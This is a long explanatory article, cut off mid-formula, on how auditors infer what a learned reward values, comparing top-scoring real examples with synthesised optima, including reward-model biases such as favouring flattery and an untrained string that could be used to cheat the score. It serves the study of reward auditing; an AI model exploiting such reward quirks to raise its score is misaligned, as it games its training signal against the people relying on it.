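# Synthetic optima and top-scoring real examples as evidence of what a learned reward values

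## What a learned reward is, and two ways to ask what it values

A learned reward is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input into a number. One example is an image classifier's class score, such as the number it returns for "goose" when given a picture. Another is the output of a reward model, a network that takes a prompt (the text a user sends) and a response, and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers use reward models in place of human judgement when training chatbots, because people cannot read every answer that a language model writes during training. Training pushes the language model towards answers that score high, so if something raises the score by mistake, the language model may learn to produce it.

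An auditor who wants to know what a score favours can gather real inputs, score them all and examine the highest-scoring ones. The auditor can also search for the text or image with the highest possible score, even if nobody would ever write or photograph it. The two methods often give different answers because training leaves much of the scoring undetermined.

### From preference pairs to a score

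Training starts from comparisons. For a prompt x, a person sees two responses and picks the better one; call the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻. The reward model r gives each a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns the two numbers into the probability that a person picks y⁺:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

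Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

According to *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this is still the common objective. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points has a loss of 0.13, while one that it ranks wrongly by two points has a loss of 2.13, so training adjusts the model mostly in response to its mistakes.

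*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the procedure in practice. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. The developers took a language model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, removed the final layer, which scores possible next words, and trained the rest to output one number. The reward model therefore began with whatever the language model had picked up from its earlier training. In a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was not much room to do better.

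### Which scores can be compared

The loss contains r only as a difference between two responses to the same prompt. Add to every score an amount C(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two rewards equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal language model. If two responses to one prompt score 5 and 3, and two responses to another score 101 and 99, the higher-scoring response in each pair has the same 88% predicted chance of being preferred. The comparisons don't show that the response scoring 99 is better than the one scoring 5.

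The zero point of the scores is arbitrary too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum score, which makes no sense if each model has its own C(x), so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Without such adjustments, offsets differ widely between models. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten reward models the same prompt and the same one-token responses, the models' mean scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6.

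For an audit, this means ranking responses within one prompt. Pooling the responses to a thousand prompts and sorting them by raw score may only pick out prompts that happen to have a high C(x). Rankings within a prompt also need some caution. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that comparisons are meaningful only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

A classifier also has a free constant, but it has one for each image. For an image I, it computes a logit S_c(I) for each class c, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j). Adding the same amount to every logit of one image changes no probability, so sorting photographs by their goose logit compares numbers whose offsets the labels don't determine. Sorting by probability avoids this problem, but the probability of "goose" also rises when the evidence for every other class falls. For this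 reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, searched for images that maximise the logit, and they got less recognisable pictures when they tried the probability. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the journal Distill, reports the same result but suggests that the softmax may just be harder to optimise through.

### Exemplars and synthetic optima

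Fix a prompt x, and let D be the candidate pool, a finite set of real responses to it. The exemplars are the top of that pool:

Top_k(D) = the k responses y in D with the highest r(x, y)

The synthetic optimum ignores the pool and ranges over Y, the set of all possible responses:

y* = argmax over y in Y of r(x, y)

where "argmax" means the input at which the function is largest. For a classifier, drop the prompt, read y as an image and put the class score in place of r.

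Searchers seldom leave the search this free, because unconstrained optima tend to look like noise. They add a prior, a constraint that keeps the search near natural inputs. It can be a penalty R(y) with a weight λ:

y*_λ = argmax over y in Y of [r(x, y) − λR(y)]

The prior can be a penalty, such as the one Simonyan and colleagues placed on the squared size of the pixel values. It can also be an image generator G that turns a short code h into a natural-looking picture, in which case the search is for the code that maximises the score of G(h). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe both forms in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. If the prior permits only members of D, the search becomes a ranking again. *Feature Visualization* therefore places the two methods at the ends of one spectrum, with searches under weaker or stronger priors in between.

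Because every real response is also a possible one, y* scores at least as high as the best exemplar. Most actual searches find only a local maximum, but the best exemplar provides an easy check, since an unconstrained search that ends with a lower score has failed. Occasionally Y is small enough to score completely. Christian and colleagues restricted responses to a single token (a word or word fragment) and scored the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, so they found the true maximum for single-token responses.

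### Three claims in one phrase

"The reward model values X" can mean that adding X to an ordinary response, without changing anything else, raises its score. It can also mean that a language model trained against the score would learn to produce more X, or that the highest-scoring possible input contains X. None of these claims implies another, and a good deal of disagreement between auditors comes from one of them proving the third claim but reporting it as the first.

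Exemplars are ordinary inputs, so they bear on the claim about ordinary inputs, but they show what accompanies a high score, not what produces it. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit in an image network that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch. From the photograph alone, we can't tell whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Text has the same problem. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o read pairs of responses, one of which a reward model had scored higher, and named the features it judged responsible for the gap. The researchers then added each feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. With one widely used reward model, only 36% of the features moved the score in the expected direction in both edits. Clumsy rewriting may explain some of those failures, but a reader's account of why a response scored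 well is clearly a hypothesis to test.

A synthetic optimum is direct evidence for the claim about the highest score, provided the search worked. *Feature Visualization* argues that it also separates causes from correlates, because nothing pushes the search to add features that don't raise the score. This is true in the region where the search ended, but networks are nonlinear, so a feature that raises the score a lot there may add nothing to a normal paragraph. Distinguishing a learned preference from an artefact of strange inputs therefore requires separate tests.

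Neither kind of evidence settles what training would do. The standard method maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the starting language model π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

A response's final probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows with its score. A response with an enormous score may therefore still be rare if the starting model, π_ref, almost never writes it. Synthetic optima do not reflect π_ref at all, and exemplars reflect it only to the extent that the pool resembles what the language model writes. Exemplars also cannot show over-optimisation, where the learned score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

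### A toy reward

A reward with three terms is enough to make the two methods disagree:

r = 2q + 0.01L + 30z

Here q is the quality of a response, from 0 to 1, and L is its length in words. No response in the data is longer than 400 words, but the search may go up to 2,000. The feature z is 1 if the response contains some odd string of symbols and 0 otherwise, and it is always 0 in the training data.

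The length term is realistic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and reward even for models trained to have no length bias. (A correlation like that could also arise if longer answers were better, which is the very confusion the toy is meant to show.)

| Response | q | L | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough answer | 0.95 | 390 | 0 | 1.90 + 3.90 = 5.80 |
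| Good, full answer | 0.90 | 370 | 0 | 1.80 + 3.70 = 5.50 |
| Good, slightly shorter answer | 0.85 | 350 | 0 | 1.70 + 3.50 = 5.20 |
| Long, rambling answer | 0.20 | 380 | 0 | 0.40 + 3.80 = 4.20 |
| Middling answer | 0.60 | 240 | 0 | 1.20 + 2.40 = 3.60 |
| Short, excellent answer | 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 1.90 + 0.60 = 2.50 |
| Synthetic optimum | 1.00 | 2,000 | 1 | 2 + 20 + 30 = 52 |

An auditor who reads the top three real responses finds good, long answers, which fit a reward for quality, for length, or for any mixture of the two. The lower-scoring responses are more informative. The rambling answer beats the short, excellent one by 1.7 points, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the excellent answer a 15% chance of winning. Over the range in the data, length can change the score by four points and quality by two. But a top-three list leaves out those lower-scoring responses, and a pool in which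 every long answer was also good would not have included the rambling one.

The real responses give no evidence about how the reward values z, because changing its weight from 30 to 0 or −30 leaves all their scores the same. Training couldn't determine this weight either. If w is the weight on z and Δ is the score gap in a pair, the slope of the loss with respect to w is −(1 − σ(Δ))(z⁺ − z⁻). This is zero for every pair, so w stays at its initial value unless a separate penalty shrinks it. The same happens even when the feature is present, as long as it is equal on both sides of each pair.

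Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove the general version for rewards that are linear in fixed features. More comparisons bring the fitted weights closer to the true ones, but only along directions in which the paired responses differ. They also construct cases where choosing the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the same problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and pays no attention to the distance from a laptop. Any weight on that distance fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about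 the distance or overlooked it.

Of the optimum's 52 points, 30 come from z, 20 from length, and 2 from quality, which the comparisons were presumably about. The length and z terms are both extrapolations, but of different kinds. People's choices determined a slope for length, and the search follows it five times further than any example went. The 30 points from z depend on w's starting value rather than on anyone's choices. If w had started at −30, the same data would have produced a model whose optimum has no odd string and scores 22. The string does raise this model's score, and someone could use it to cheat the model, but it does not reflect anything the labellers preferred.

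How a prior changes the optimum depends on its strength. The odd string stays in the optimum with a penalty of 29 but drops out at 31. If the string is forbidden and length is capped at 400 words, the optimum is a perfect 400-word answer that scores 6.00. That score is barely above the best exemplar's, and the effects of quality and length still can't be separated.

Now suppose the starting language model writes the string once in 10²⁰ responses. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by e³⁰, about 10¹³, and the string turns up once in ten million responses. With β = 0.5, the reward and its optimum are the same, but the factor is e⁶⁰, about 10²⁶, and nearly every response contains the string.

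Real reward models also have features like z, though the data usually constrain them weakly rather than not at all, as here. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution varied by about a percentage point or less. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs were used to pick the best of 16 responses, they chose different responses more than half the time on both summaries and chat.

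The choice of base model has a clearer effect. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data from two starting points, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed early on, then held steady. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring the two close together, and even that much data did not close the gap between either of them and a third base model, Qwen.

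## Reading the real examples that score highest

An audit usually starts with real examples because ranking them only requires running the model on data. The auditor needs judgement to choose what to score and which of the scored examples to read.

### From a candidate pool to written hypotheses

The candidate pool should resemble the inputs that the learned reward will be used to score. For a reward model meant for training a chatbot, the pool should contain prompts like those real users send, each with several responses sampled from that chatbot. A public preference dataset is easier to obtain, but it may lack the kinds of responses the chatbot tends to write.

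One pool of real examples may not be enough to show what a reward values. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a network that scores images for visual appeal. Developers used it to choose training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers began with about 1.2 billion captioned web images. Above a score of 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, images whose captions mentioned women were over-represented and those whose captions mentioned men were under-represented. The captions contained little information about artistic style, so the researchers also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5. Of these, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections.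 The museum pool had few modern works, so they added 81,444 images from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. There, 208 of 214 pictures by the French cityscape painter Edouard Cortès reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

For a reward model, the auditor next scores every response and sorts the responses within each prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score from its responses' scores removes the arbitrary offset C(x). The auditor can then look across prompts for the responses that score furthest above their prompt's average.

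Image rewards that take no prompt can have hidden offsets too. About 60% of the images used to train the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor came from a photography contest site, where voters judged each picture against the contest's theme. Taylor and colleagues point out that these votes can be compared within a theme but not between themes, and that pictures in contests on themes like fear tended to get lower votes. The predictor may therefore score grim photographs low because of how the contests worked, even if voters thought they were good.

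Features of the top-scoring examples can be just as common further down the ranking. Taylor and colleagues drew a few images at random from each band of scores. The 27 images scoring at least 6.5 consisted of 11 landscapes or nature scenes, 9 cityscapes and 7 pictures of people. People also appeared in 20 of the 30 images between 5.5 and 6.5, and in 10 of the 40 below 5.5. Having a person in the picture therefore does little to separate high scores from low ones, although the top images alone make it look as if the predictor favours people.

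*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) measured what is lost by looking only at the strongest examples, though it studied features inside language models rather than rewards. One model wrote a description of a feature from texts that activated it, and another used the description to tell activating texts from other texts. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were short and specific, but they often failed on texts that activated the feature weakly. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A sensible compromise is to form a hypothesis from the top-scoring examples, then check whether it also explains the order of examples in the middle and at the bottom.

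The most informative comparison is between a high-scoring and a low-scoring response to the same prompt, because the topic and request are the same for both. From just 50 such pairs scored by one reward model, He and colleagues extracted six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. They then fine-tuned three reward models on data designed to counter these biases. All three improved on two tests of reward-model bias, so at least some of the six were probably real.

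The reading should end with a written list of hypotheses, each specific enough to be proven wrong. "Well-organised answers score higher" is too vague. "Among answers of equal length, those with headings score higher" specifies a feature, a comparison and a direction, so a controlled edit can test it later.

### ARGO: searching for a rubric that matches the score

Few auditors can read thousands of pairs. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, automated the job at OpenAI with a method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). ARGO looks for a rubric, a written set of grading criteria, under which a language model acting as judge makes the same choices as the reward model. For pairs of responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the objective is

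minimise over rubrics: the average of KL( P_rm(y₁ beats y₂ | x), P_judge(y₁ beats y₂ | x, rubric) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the judge's probabilities are from the reward model's. If both give the first response an 88% chance of winning, the divergence is zero. If the reward model stays at 88%, the divergence is 0.33 when the judge gives 50% and 1.51 when the judge gives 12%. The judge is therefore penalized most for disagreeing where the reward model is confident.

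The search uses reinforcement learning. In each round, a language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of training pairs. An update then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like those that agreed best. The language model also gets a rewritten prompt that includes earlier attempts and feedback on what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. One of the best rubrics for A ranked relevance and concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and using a confident, affirming tone, and it penalised refusing to guess. The rubric for B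 favoured exactly the requested answer with few extras, and refusals of under 60 words. It penalised invented details, menus of options and false claims to have done things, such as sending an email.

Users and experts saw different prompts and different responses, and the researchers note that the rubrics reflect both, so this difference may not be due to taste alone. The rubrics for B also became simpler over time. Early ones contained rules that capped the total score, for instance if a response included a made-up citation. Later ones used percentage weights, and the last ones dropped most of the rules and left the judge to combine the criteria. Agreement rose as the rubrics changed, perhaps because the judge applies simple rubrics more consistently, so their form may reflect the judge rather than the reward model.

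For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences reached about 76% agreement on new pairs, against about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward model smooths out noise in human choices. If the test was agreement with the reward model, as elsewhere in their post, we should expect the first set of rubrics to do somewhat better anyway, because only that set was trained on the reward model's preferences. Even at 76%, the judge and the reward model disagree on about one pair in four, so a good deal of what the reward model learned is either missing from the rubric or too hard for the judge to apply.

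The same method worked on a reward model trained on people's aesthetic comparisons of web pages. Each pair of pages had the same content but a different visual design. The rubrics gave most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to usability and whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model gave the higher score to a page with a better layout but broken buttons. One pair can't show how much broken buttons generally lower the score, but the rubrics are a reason to test this.

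ARGO also acknowledges that its single rubric for a whole domain may be too coarse when good answers differ between kinds of task. It leaves open whether removing a criterion from the rubric, and training a model against the edited version, would remove the corresponding behaviour.

### From top examples to edited prompts

Another way to find hypotheses is to break the reward model's internal activity into parts and rank examples by each part. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a reward model of about seven billion parameters, trained on a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature matches something a person can recognise.

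They kept the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, with the largest reward gap between the response people chose and the one they rejected. They used a fast approximation to pick out the 300 features, of 32,000 in a layer, that seemed to affect the reward most. They then removed each one to measure its real effect and read the responses whose rewards changed most. One feature was active on "I don't know". Removing this feature from a response that contained the phrase raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02.

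Riggs then tested new prompts written for the purpose. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Web addresses lowered the reward so much that a response with a made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Removing the features usually cancelled only part of these effects, so other features must have contributed. Features that were active on film titles and famous names also looked influential, but Riggs couldn't use them to write prompts that changed the reward.

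A commenter on the post asked whether reading scored examples and editing them would have found the same things. The study doesn't make that comparison. Riggs replied that features help an auditor notice when an edit changes more than intended, such as when shortening a response also removes its final punctuation. Another commenter counted strings in the training data. Of the pairs in which only one response contained "https://", people had rejected that response in 940 and chosen it in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. Counting strings can reveal these patterns without an autoencoder, but someone must first think to look for web addresses.

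### Spurious cues in image classifiers

Reading top-scoring examples has worked most clearly for finding spurious cues in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Spurious cues are things that often appear with an object but aren't part of it. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) examined 232 classes and the five internal features that contributed most to each. Five crowd workers judged each feature from the five images that activated it most, heat maps of the relevant regions, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature. By majority vote, the workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 features responded to the background or a separate object, and 93 classes had at least one such feature.

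Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, covered all 1,000 classes. They wrote the logit of a class k as a sum of components plus a constant,

S_k(I) = α₁(I) + α₂(I) + … + constant,

where each component captures one way in which the training images of that class differ from each other. They then ranked the images by each component separately. This matters because ordinary photographs of hummingbirds could fill the top of a ranking by the full hummingbird logit. The top images for one component all contained a bird feeder, and an image synthesised to maximise that component showed a feeder and no bird. Examining a class took about 45 seconds, or 13 hours for the whole dataset, and produced 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

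To check the findings, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that contained a cue but not the object. Four classifiers labelled feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds, even when there were bees on the feeder and "bee" was an available class. Classifiers also labelled graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus as koalas. The team built a test set from 100 cues with 75 photographs each and measured how often a real image of the class got a higher class probability than a cue-only photograph. A perfect classifier would score 1. The network ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when trained first on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. The larger version has separate classes for some of the spurious cues, such as bird feeders. The team kept only photographs that had misled at least two of four reference classifiers, so the test shows that the cues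 can trigger a class but doesn't measure how often they do so in everyday use.

Finding no spurious cue in the top-scoring examples is weak evidence that none exists. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that when other researchers extended the crowd-worker approach to all of ImageNet, they found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of the classes and missed the feeder as a cue for hummingbirds.

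SpurLens instead starts with possible cues. GPT-4 proposes objects that might act as cues, a detector ranks real images by how clearly each cue is present, and Hosseini and colleagues compare a model's answers on the top and bottom of that ranking. In their tests of models that take both images and text, Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual settings such as warehouses. On photographs from the COCO dataset, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% with the strongest cue for each object to 67.6% without it. They chose the cue with the largest gap for each object, which exaggerates the typical effect, although they also checked the gaps against a random baseline. Streets also differ from warehouses in more than one way, so the fire hydrant comparison can't show which part of the scene matters.

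### Features that occur together

That last difficulty affects any evidence from unedited examples. Singla and Feizi describe a feature that was strongly active on an image of a cougar and some wires. The heat map covered both, so it didn't show which one the feature responded to. They had to alter the image to increase the feature's activation before they found that it was the wires.

Many features of text tend to occur together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies biases towards length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and a long answer is likely to have more paragraphs and more bold text than a short one. Suppose a pool of 100 responses has 45 long ones with headings, 45 short ones without headings, 5 long ones without headings and 5 short ones with headings. Long answers with headings will fill most of the top of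 the ranking whether length or headings raise the reward, so an auditor has to rely mostly on the ten mixed cases to separate the two. The auditor can look for more mixed cases or match responses on length before comparing them, but both approaches fail when there are almost no mixed cases.

Automated reading doesn't remove the problem. If warm answers in ARGO's data also tend to be more concrete, a rubric that mentions only warmth may agree with the reward model nearly as often as one that mentions only concreteness. Xu (2026) similarly argues about image rewards, in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, that even if photorealistic images score higher across a large collection, we can't infer from this how altering a single image will change its score.

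### How the pool changes the story

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the same unit could seem to have different meanings depending on the dataset. BERT is a language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, which the paper calls neurons. On questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. On sentences from novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

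The researchers repeated this with 25 neurons and four datasets. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets, and random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns in 82% of sets. So a clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences was not evidence that the neuron represented anything in particular.

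Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's representation space, so the top-scoring sentences differ between datasets. Sentences with similar meanings also sit close together in that space, so the cluster furthest along a direction produces a list with a common theme, even if the theme doesn't grow stronger along the direction as a whole. Finally, annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns, reporting from about 0.6 to 1.6 per direction. Some meanings did carry over between datasets. The frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in roughly a quarter of cases within one dataset, but in only 1.9% of cases across all four.

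A reward score should be less prone to this than an arbitrary neuron, because it was trained for the same task on all its data, but it isn't immune. The museum and WikiArt images suggest that the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor favours realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) scored a small selection of photographs, snapshots, black-and-white images and anime, and concluded that the same predictor rates anime and casual snapshots too highly. Both can be true, but an auditor with only one of these pools would have reached very different conclusions depending on which it was.

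Even two random samples from the same dataset can lead to different conclusions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models describe the features of sparse autoencoders and score how well the descriptions predicted activity. On three of their four measures, the ten best-described features from one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten from another draw about as much as expected by chance, or less. The descriptions stayed similar in wording even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing the wording wouldn't have revealed the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the dataset, how many examples the reader saw and how they were chosen, the number of independent draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability.

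The same precautions suit a reward audit. An auditor can use pools from several sources, split each in half, and keep only the hypotheses that appear in both halves. The auditor can also mix random sets with the top-scoring ones, without labelling which is which, to see how readily the reader finds patterns that aren't there.

### What the pool leaves out

A hypothesis about behaviour that never occurs in the pool won't come up. If a chatbot does something once in 10,000 responses, a random pool of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A pool needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example, which must then score high enough for somebody to read it.

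Even a large pool of examples can miss features if its text differs from the training data. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens of web text. With text closer to the original training data, the share fell to 1%.

A pool of real examples can have gaps because the score was already used to filter it. LAION had used the predictor to select the web images in the study by Taylor and colleagues, all of which scored at least 4.5, so the images it scores lowest were missing. Other gaps are accidental. Riggs believed, without having checked, that the assistant in Anthropic's data never said "Thank you. No problem!", though it did say "My pleasure" after a user's thanks. If so, no ranking of that dataset would have shown how much the phrase raises the reward. The toy example had the same kind of gap, since none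 of its real responses contained the odd string worth 30 points.

Top-scoring examples can also mislead if someone has tampered with the model. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) shows that a developer can change which images most activate a network's internal units while barely changing its outputs. Rankings by the final score are harder to manipulate this way, because changing them means changing the outputs.

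## Synthesising the images a model scores highest

If no real example in the pool contains a feature, an auditor can build an input that does. This method, called activation maximisation, comes from research on image classifiers. It suits images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and one calculation shows how to change every pixel to raise the score. Researchers have since run the same kind of search on learned rewards, first for simulated agents and then for image generators.

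### Climbing from noise

Training a network adjusts its weights to fit a set of images. Activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image:

maximise over images x: f(x) − λR(x)

Here f is the number to raise, and λR is the weighted penalty for unnatural images. The search starts from x₀, an image of random noise, and repeats the step

x_{t+1} = x_t + η[∇f(x_t) − λ∇R(x_t)]

The gradient ∇f(x_t) lists how fast f rises as each pixel value increases, and η is the step size. The search stops after a set number of steps or once f passes a threshold.

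In an audit of a classifier, f is usually a class score. It can also be the activity of one neuron, which responds to one region of the image, or of a channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image. *Feature Visualization* mostly used channels.

Maximising the logit usually gives a more recognisable picture than maximising the probability, but the picture may show features that similar classes share. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image built to raise the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. To find what sets hartebeest apart, an auditor has to maximise the probability, which works well only with a strong prior.

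### Why a search without a prior ends in noise

With λ = 0, the search usually produces an image that means nothing to a person. Nguyen and colleagues started from noise and raised the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, until it classified the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static. In a 2015 paper, the same three researchers had called such pictures fooling images. Similarly, a search that starts from a photograph of a school bus can make a network classify it as an ostrich while barely changing how the picture looks.

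Part of the reason is that many tiny changes add up. A CaffeNet input is 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1 and changes the logit at an average rate of 0.01, up or down. Moving every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the logit would be too small a change to notice, but it would raise the logit by 154,587 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15 points. If the other logits don't change, that multiplies the odds of the class by more than three million. Drawing a pepper would take coordinated changes to thousands of pixels, and an image can score highly without them.

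The network's design also contributes to the noise. Many image networks shrink the image as they process it, by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important cause of the noise but says that nobody fully understands the noise. It also reports that a long enough search tends to show, beneath the noise, some of what the unit detects.

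### What each prior adds

The simplest remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose an image contains a wave pattern with k cycles across its width and strength a, and the score rises by g per unit of strength. A penalty on squared differences grows roughly as k²a², so the search maximises

ga − λk²a², which peaks at a = g / (2λk²)

A pattern ten times finer must therefore raise the score 100 times as fast to appear just as strongly. This removes static, but it also weakens sharp edges, which need fine detail. Blurring the image a little at each step has a similar effect, and a filter that blurs everything except edges does slightly better.

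With random shifts, the search moves, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so in effect it maximises the average score over many transformed copies. This discourages static that scores highly only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid, and favours images such as a pepper, which is still recognisable when moved a few pixels.

Frequency weighting represents the image as a sum of waves and rescales them so that all frequencies count equally, because natural images have much stronger coarse patterns than fine ones. It also separates colours that tend to vary together. This changes the direction of steepest ascent but doesn't move the maxima, so the search may reach a different one. *Feature Visualization* combined frequency weighting with random transformations for most of its pictures. Each took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five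 degrees and changes in size of up to 5%, followed by a second, smaller shift.

These priors make small patches look natural but have little effect on the whole. A search for a bell pepper may still scatter several pieces of pepper across the picture. To get whole objects, the search can change the input of an image generator instead of the pixels. In a method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and the step becomes

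h_{t+1} = h_t + η[∇f(G(h_t)) − λ∇R(h_t)]

with both gradients taken with respect to the code. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, and the search can reach only pictures that G can draw. The results have more natural colours and shapes than those of the earlier methods.

### The price of a clear picture

A synthesised image of a whole pepper is easier to recognise than one of scattered pieces, but it may be worse evidence about the classifier. If the classifier relies only on shiny green skin to identify a bell pepper, the scattered pieces are the more accurate picture of what it learned. The generator was trained on photographs, where peppers are usually whole, so it may draw a whole one even if the classifier ignores shape. An auditor can check this by scoring both images. If the pieces score as high as the whole pepper, the pepper's shape probably came from the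 generator.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that their generator's pictures look much like the nine real images that activate each unit most. This may mean the method is faithful, or that the prior is so strong that the search can find little beyond what those real images showed. A strong prior also brings back the problem of correlated features. If the generator learned only from photographs of hummingbirds at feeders, it will tend to draw both even when only one of them raises the score.

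The auditor therefore needs to know what the prior could have supplied by itself. A smoothness penalty contains no information about birds, feeders or peppers, so any that appear in the picture came from the network. If the prior is an image generator, the auditor can run the same search on a different score and see which features still appear.

### One optimum shows one kind of input

A class can have several kinds of high-scoring image. A dog classifier should respond both to close-ups of faces and to full side views, but each search climbs towards one maximum and so shows only one kind. Nguyen and colleagues report that restarting the search from different noise often produces similar images. Starting from real images gives more varied results. One method groups the training images by appearance and starts one search from the average of each group.

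*Feature Visualization* instead optimises several images together and penalises them for being alike:

maximise Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − μ Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)

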